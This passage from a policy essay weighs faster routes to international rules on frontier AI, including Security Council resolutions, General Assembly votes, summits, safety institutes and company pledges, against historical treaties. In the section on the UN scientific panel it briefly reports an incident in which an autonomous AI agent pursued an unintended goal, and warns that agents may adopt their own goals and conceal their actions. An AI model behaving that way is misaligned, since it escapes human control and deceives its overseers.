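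Eight months is still a long time in AI. At METR's rate, the time horizon would grow almost fivefold before an adjustment took effect, so members would have to set limits for the models they expected rather than the ones they had. They would also need an agreed measure of danger. Ozone scientists could rank each chemical by how much ozone a kilogram of it destroys, but nothing comparable exists for AI models. The usual substitute is the number of operations used to train a model, which is not a very good measure of danger.

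Consent is the harder obstacle. A state that joins the Montreal Protocol accepts that other members may later tighten its obligations against its wishes. Members have so far agreed on these adjustments by consensus, but the possibility of a vote gives a reluctant state a reason to compromise. It is hard to imagine Washington or Beijing accepting such an arrangement for frontier AI. American courts have also been wary of treaty rules that other countries help to change after the Senate has approved the treaty. In 2006 a federal appeals court held that the members' later decisions on exemptions for a pesticide were not law that American judges could enforce. Those were ordinary decisions rather than adjustments, but an American negotiator would certainly cite the case.

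### Whether a late rule is still worth having

Suppose that AI causes a serious incident in 3 per cent of years if there are no rules. Governments can either agree within two years on a weak rule that halves the risk, or spend ten years on a strong one that cuts it by 90 per cent. Over twenty years, the expected number of incidents is

weak rule: (2 × 0.03) + (18 × 0.015) = 0.33

strong rule: (10 × 0.03) + (10 × 0.003) = 0.33.

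The two rules come out equal, but if the danger grows over time, the later years count for more and the strong rule does better, even though it arrives eight years later. Rapid progress in AI can therefore be a reason to persist with a slow negotiation, roughly the opposite of the argument about pace.

The numbers are invented, and the example makes two generous assumptions: that the strong rule still fits the technology when it takes effect, which requires some of the drafting described above, and that the world can recover from any incident. If an incident could be a permanent catastrophe, the first ten years matter far more, since there might be nobody left to benefit from the treaty. Governments could also adopt the weak rule after two years and replace it with the strong one after ten, which would lower the expected number of incidents to 0.21.

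The premises therefore show only that a decade-long process cannot govern frontier AI if it produces nothing in the meantime, or if it fixes technical details that members cannot change without repeating the whole process. People usually draw a broader conclusion from these premises.

### Rules made too soon

Moving faster also has a drawback. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, businesses and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is expensive and slow. Collingridge cited a British royal commission from the early days of the motor car, which thought the most serious problem was the dust cars raised from untarred roads.

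A treaty on AI from 2016 might have made a similar mistake. Its negotiators would probably have been thinking of self-driving cars and game-playing programs, and could easily have missed the language models that now worry the Council. Slow talks at least give negotiators time to find out what they are regulating. Kratsios could fairly use this argument against rules for dangers nobody has yet seen, although that summer's break-ins weakened it.

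The dilemma is less severe when people can name the harm in advance, even if they cannot predict the technology. States could ban blinding lasers early because everyone understood what blindness was. People can likewise decide, without knowing how AI will work in 2030, that it should not help anyone start a pandemic. The risk of regulating too early is greatest for rules about technique, such as a required training method or a fixed limit on computing power.

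Collingridge advised preferring decisions that people can easily reverse once they discover a mistake. An expiry date is one way to do this. The 1899 conference that banned gas projectiles also banned dropping explosives from balloons, but only for five years, because delegates could not tell how flight would develop. The weakness of this method is that states can decline to renew a ban, as several major powers did in 1907, seven years before aircraft were bombing European cities.

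Rules that an agency could revise worked better for biologists. In 1974 leading researchers asked their colleagues to pause some experiments that combined genes from different organisms, because the work might create a dangerous microbe. The US National Institutes of Health issued strict safety guidelines in 1976 and began to relax them within about three years, as evidence accumulated that most of the work was safer than expected. If the same restrictions had been in a treaty that 128 governments could amend only by consensus, any one government could have kept them in place.

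## Faster ways to agree and what each gives up

Biologists in the 1970s could relax their rules quickly because a single American agency had written them. No agency has that authority over governments, so states that want quicker rules for AI have to seek consent from fewer countries or ask less of each one. Including the United States and China slows talks, because both can refuse and both have a lot to lose. States that go ahead without them can move fast but cannot restrain the companies that build most frontier AI.

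On the earlier scale from 0 to 10, most states wanted a rule of strength 8, but consensus could produce at most a 2. The willing states could adopt the 8 on their own within a year or two, or everyone could adopt the 2. If the benefit is the strength of the rule multiplied by the share of the dangerous activity it covers, the willing states do better alone when they account for more than a quarter of that activity, since 8 × 0.25 = 2. States outside the United States and China account for much less than a quarter of frontier AI, so a coalition without either country would achieve less than the consensus rule. The calculation also overstates how much a small coalition could reduce the risk of loss of control, because that risk depends on the least careful developer anywhere.

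Governments have several faster routes than a treaty negotiated by consensus:

| Route | Are the United States and China in it? | Speed | Does it bind? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council resolution under Chapter VII | Yes, and either can veto it | Weeks or months | Yes, all UN members | Mostly states reporting on themselves |
| General Assembly resolution | Both can vote, neither can veto | Months | No | Nobody |
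| Treaty adopted by an Assembly vote | Only if they ratify it | Weeks to adopt, often years to take effect | Only states that ratify it | Depends on the treaty |
| G20 and AI summits | Usually present, but they do not always sign | Months | No | Nobody |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Only the United States | Months | No | Institutes, if companies cooperate |
| Company commitments | Some companies from both | Weeks or months | No | Mostly the companies |

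### Laws made by the Security Council

The Security Council has twice written what amounts to a law for the whole world. On 28 September 2001, seventeen days after the attacks on New York and Washington, it unanimously adopted Resolution 1373 under Chapter VII. The resolution required every UN member to criminalize financing terrorism, deny terrorists safe haven and freeze their assets. A 1999 treaty already contained many of the duties on financing, but only four states had ratified it at the time of the attacks.

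Resolution 1540 took longer. President George W. Bush proposed the idea to the General Assembly in September 2003, and the Council adopted the resolution on 28 April 2004, again unanimously. It requires every state to pass laws banning non-state actors (people and groups not working for a government) from making or acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control the materials they would need. The permanent five negotiated privately for months before most other governments saw a draft. China got a reference to intercepting shipments removed. India, which was not on the Council, objected that the Council was taking over the role of legislating for everyone.

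States report to committees of the Council on how they are carrying out the two resolutions, but the committees cannot compel access to a laboratory or a bank. Most governments missed the first deadline for reports under Resolution 1540. The Council adopted Resolution 1373 hastily in 2001 without defining terrorism, and some governments used the laws the resolution required against their domestic opponents.

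All five permanent members accepted these duties because they feared the same terrorists and already had similar laws. But a resolution limiting the training of frontier models would fall mainly on American and Chinese companies, and the United States would almost certainly veto it. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict*, the Council mostly has the machinery to deal with AI but lacks the political will to adapt it, and permanent members that are developing military AI will resist rules for it.

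Even sympathetic members have been cautious. On 31 December 2025, Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece issued a joint statement on AI and international security that took no position on how to govern AI. The Stimson Center attributes the statement's careful wording to divisions among UN members over whether the Council should have any role in governing AI.

The Council might pass a narrower resolution requiring every state to criminalize using AI to help a terrorist group build a biological weapon. Fu asked for firm action against terrorists who misuse AI, and American officials have left room for cooperation on specific dangers. Resolution 1540 arguably covers this already, because it prohibits such groups from making these weapons by any means, so a new resolution would be useful only if it added something, such as a requirement that developers test whether their models can help build them.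 Even then, it would not address a system that escapes from a careful company's laboratory.

An AI disaster could also change the permanent members' minds within weeks, as the September 11 attacks did. But waiting for a disaster would be a poor way to deal with any harm that governments could not undo.

### Votes in the General Assembly

No state has a veto in the General Assembly, where a resolution needs a majority of the members voting, or two-thirds on important questions. But its resolutions on subjects like AI are only recommendations.

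The Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, with 152 votes in favour. The resolution asked Guterres to collect governments' views and placed the subject on the Assembly's agenda for the following year (Human Rights Watch, 2024). On 2 December 2024 the Assembly voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to create a new forum to discuss the weapons. The United States supported both resolutions, and China abstained both times.

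A year later, on 1 December 2025, the American government changed sides and joined Russia, Israel, North Korea, Belarus and Burundi in opposing a resolution that encouraged members of the CCW to finish their work "with a view to future negotiations". The resolution still passed by 164 votes to 6, with China among seven abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. In October 2026 a further resolution won 163 votes, according to the headline of Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

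The resolutions therefore lost very few votes when the United States stopped supporting them. But the loss of American support mattered a great deal in Geneva a month later, where a single objection was enough to prevent negotiations. The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) also names Israel as an opponent of binding rules there. The roughly 100 states that backed such rules could ask the Assembly to convene treaty negotiations under its own voting rules, as states did for the nuclear ban. They would probably get a treaty sooner, but without the main military powers.

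Two other votes on 1 December 2025 show how states with the technology react when the majority gives them instructions. The Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand human control over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. Britain, France, Russia and the United States voted against, although the United States had affirmed much the same principle with China a year earlier. They probably objected less to human control than to other countries telling them how to run their arsenals. A milder resolution, which only arranged informal exchanges on military AI in Geneva, passed by 167 to 5, but the United States and Russia opposed that too.

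Voting can also divide states that broadly agree. On 25 November 2026 an Assembly committee approved a Russian draft on the UN's role in discussing non-military AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. The United States, the European Union, Britain and Japan objected or voted against it, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The EU supports a UN role in AI but complained that the draft was an attempt to influence a separate review before states had discussed its substance. The 79 supporters make up about 41 per cent of the UN's members, too few to present the text as the world's view.

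### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

The Assembly's most useful work on AI so far has been to create two institutions. In September 2024 governments agreed in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding UN agreement on digital technology, to set up a scientific panel and a yearly dialogue. Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations on the details, and the Assembly approved both bodies by consensus on 26 August 2025. Governments reached consensus in less than a year because neither body can tell a government or company what to do.

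That agreement broke down in February 2026, when the Assembly met to appoint the panel's 40 experts and the United States asked for a recorded vote. Its representative called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The Assembly appointed the experts by 117 votes to 2. Only Paraguay sided with the United States, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Ukraine supported the panel but distrusted the Russian expert, who it said had close links to state institutions and helped manage a state-owned bank. If the appointments had needed consensus, the American objection could have left the panel without members.

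The panel has worked quickly since then. It published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than five months after the experts' terms began. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reports the panel's warning that by the time evidence about AI is clear, it may be too late to act. On 21 September the panel released a shorter study of the break-in at Hugging Face, about two months after the event and two days before Bengio spoke to the Security Council.

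The panel's account of that incident is more specific than most diplomatic texts on AI. The panel defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. Bengio said that three conditions for it had come together outside a laboratory: a goal the developers did not intend, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) gives the immediate lesson as the neglect of basic cybersecurity. The panel was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they do. It did not predict a severe loss of control.

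A shared definition of this kind could save negotiators years, given how long the CCW's members spent describing an autonomous weapon. But the panel reviews existing evidence and cannot order OpenAI or DeepSeek to hand over records, and its reports are not allowed to prescribe policy. It also has to keep the trust of governments that want different things from it. At the February vote, China asked it to make a core issue of capacity-building, meaning help for countries that lack the skills and equipment to use AI, while Britain stressed the panel's independence and scientific rigour. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such bodies lose authority when they fail to balance political legitimacy and scientific credibility.

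The Global Dialogue has produced less. At its first meeting, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, Guterres announced a child safety pledge, a fund for AI, a network for training and an initiative on AI's environmental effects (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026, *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*). None of these limits frontier AI. In their summary, published in September, the chairs acknowledged that governments still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance".

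South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis will chair the second meeting, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) points out that their task is harder than their predecessors' because they must also hold talks among governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities. These understandings would feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027, two years after the Dialogue began. Every country has a seat, but not all can make much use of it. Zambia abstained on the Russian draft in November because nobody had secured money for poorer countries to participate meaningfully in the May meeting.

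### Summits, safety institutes and company promises

The G20 seems a good compromise between speed and inclusion, but its AI principles are voluntary and its members have no procedure for checking whether anyone follows them. The group includes the United States and China, along with 17 other countries, the European Union and the African Union. In June 2019 its members endorsed principles for "human-centred" AI, which drew on those the OECD had adopted about a month earlier.

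The G20 also works by consensus, and its smaller membership helps less than it might seem because it includes the most reluctant governments. In November 2025 the United States boycotted the Johannesburg summit, and the other members issued a declaration without it. Britain could also go ahead without the United States in 2027 if Washington rejects its proposal for a single set of AI standards, but the country with the most advanced AI companies would then not have agreed to them.

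Governments started a separate series of AI summits in 2023. Britain, South Korea and France hosted the first three, and India then became the first host from the Global South, as *AI at the UN* in India's World notes.

| Summit | United States | China | Main text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Signed | Signed | Declaration that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm |
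| Seoul, May 2024 | Signed | Did not sign | Declaration on safe, innovative and inclusive AI, with plans for cooperation between safety institutes |
| Paris, February 2025 | Refused | Signed | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Signed | Signed | Voluntary declaration on spreading AI's benefits and making it trustworthy |

The summits have shown that the United States and China will sign the same text at short notice if it requires nothing of them. Britain organised the Bletchley summit in about five months and persuaded 28 countries and the EU to sign. More than eighty countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration. The United States and China signed both declarations, neither of which required companies to do anything. The Seoul summit produced more practical results with fewer governments. In Paris, the United States and Britain refused to sign, Britain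 partly because it thought the statement said too little about security.

The network of safety institutes that grew out of the Seoul summit held its first formal meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members have tested the same models in parallel to see whether institutes in different countries get the same results. Any verification system would need this kind of routine technical work. The institutes cannot compel a foreign company to provide a model. In February 2025 China presented a counterpart, a group of Chinese research bodies that could exchange test methods with the network without joining it.

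Company promises were the quickest route and went furthest in substance. At Seoul, sixteen companies, including Zhipu AI from China, promised to define what level of risk from a model they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, made safety commitments through an industry body in China. Developers from both countries have therefore accepted, on paper, commitments that their governments will not accept.

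Each company sets its own limit and judges whether it has crossed it. Several of the Seoul signatories had published nothing by the deadline, the Paris summit nine months later. A company can also rewrite its promise when a competitor releases a better model, which is when the promise would matter. The outside auditors in the White House Accord partly address this, but only for American companies.

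### The nuclear test ban treaty

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which would ban all nuclear explosions, is the clearest example of states voting when consensus was blocked. Governments began negotiating it in January 1994 at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which decides by consensus.

By the summer of 1996 they had a text that most of them could accept, but India blocked it in August. India wanted the nuclear powers to commit to disarming by a fixed date, and argued that without this the treaty would preserve their advantage. It also objected to the clause on when the treaty would take effect, which required ratification by all 44 listed states with nuclear reactors or research programmes, including India. Britain, China and Russia had insisted on a strict rule because they did not want to give up testing while India, Pakistan and Israel could still test.

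The Geneva conference could not adopt the text, so Australia took it to the General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September 1996 by 158 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions. Only Bhutan and Libya voted with India. Two weeks later the treaty opened for signature, and all five permanent members of the Security Council signed on the first day.

It did not bring the treaty into force. The Assembly had got round India's objection in Geneva but left the list of 44 in the text, so each state on it could still stop the treaty by doing nothing. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. In October 1999 the American Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48, when ratification needed 67 in favour. China has signed but not ratified, and many observers think it is waiting for the United States. Russia ratified in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023, saying that it was matching the American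 position. Nearly 180 states have ratified, but nine of the 44 are missing:

- China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified.
- Russia has signed and withdrawn its ratification.
- India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed.

The treaty has still done some good. Its signatories set up a commission that has built more than 300 monitoring stations and laboratories, which monitor the ground, sea and air for explosions and sample the atmosphere for radioactive particles. The network detected all six of North Korea's tests, and no other country is known to have carried out a nuclear explosion since 1998. But in February 2026 an American official accused China of a secret test in 2020. The network could not confirm it, and inspectors can visit a suspicious site only once the treaty is in force.

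Governments could copy the monitoring for AI. A shared register of incidents or a common set of tests could be in use years before a treaty took effect. The 44-state clause is a warning, however. Negotiators meant it to guarantee inclusion, but it gave every reluctant state a veto.

A treaty on frontier AI would face the same choice. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that about 75 per cent of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it had counted was in the United States and 15 per cent in China. If a treaty took effect once states with two-thirds of that power had ratified it, the United States would have to ratify but China would not. If the threshold were 90 per cent, both would have to ratify, so either could block the treaty indefinitely.

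The Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates sales of conventional weapons, was easier to bring into force because it needed only 50 ratifications. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on it in March 2013, but the General Assembly adopted it five days later by 154 votes to 3, and it took effect in December 2014. The United States signed it but never ratified it, and President Trump renounced the signature in 2019. Russia has not joined. China, which had abstained in the vote, joined in 2020, so a treaty that starts without a major power can sometimes gain one later.

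### Agreeing in stages

Governments might ease the conflict by having the rivals agree first and letting everyone else join later. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain did this in 1963 with an earlier, partial test ban. They had failed for five years to agree on a complete ban, mainly because detecting underground tests seemed to require inspectors on Soviet soil. In July they left underground tests out and settled the rest in Moscow in less than two weeks. The treaty took effect that October, and more than a hundred states had signed by the end of the year. France and China refused to sign, and both went on to test in the atmosphere for years.

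Climate diplomacy followed a similar order. Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced their countries' emissions targets together in November 2014, and almost every government adopted the Paris Agreement thirteen months later. The joint announcement made it harder for other governments to argue that the largest emitters were doing nothing. But the Paris targets are voluntary, and the United States has since left the agreement twice.

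For AI, the two governments could start with a few shared tests and the incident channel they agreed on in September. Once these worked, they could invite the other countries that have advanced developers or make the equipment used to produce AI chips. Taiwan would be especially hard to include. It manufactures most of the advanced chips, but it is not a UN member, and Beijing would object to its signing as a state.

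A deal between the United States and China would also remove the most likely vetoes in the Security Council, leaving Russia as the main uncertainty. In July 2015 the Council unanimously endorsed the nuclear agreement with Iran six days after negotiators finished it. The Council could make an American-Chinese rule binding on every UN member nearly as fast, with both rivals included. But the rule would depend on the two countries continuing to agree. The United States abandoned the Iran agreement in 2018 despite the Council's resolution.

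The drawback is that two countries would write the rules for more than 190. At the vote on the scientific panel, Uruguay spoke for the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, and asked for frameworks that "guarantee the fair inclusion of developing countries". The two powers would be tempted to agree on rules that protect their lead. They could, for example, require safety tests that no newcomer could afford, or restrict open-weight models that poorer countries rely on. China might resist restrictions on open-weight models because its own companies release them, but its interests could change if those companies took the lead.

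Supporters of this order can reply that a limit on American and Chinese developers would burden Kenya or Brazil very little and would protect them from accidents they cannot prevent. That is a good answer while the rule applies only to the United States and China, but a much weaker one when those two countries ask others to accept it.

Other countries would then need a real chance to change the text, as they had with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Americans and Soviets presented identical drafts in August 1967, and in only ten months other states, notably Mexico, secured a stronger right to peaceful nuclear technology and a duty on the nuclear powers to negotiate disarmament. The nuclear powers have done little to fulfil that duty, so states joining an AI agreement late would be wise to ask for benefits they could use immediately, such as access to incident reports and safety test results.

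The Global Dialogue in May 2027 would be the natural place to open an American-Chinese text to everyone, but the US government regards the Dialogue as an overreach and would probably refuse to bring a text there. Both governments would accept the G20 more easily, but most African countries would then have to rely on the African Union's single seat, and Saint Kitts and Nevis, which will help chair the Dialogue, would have no seat.
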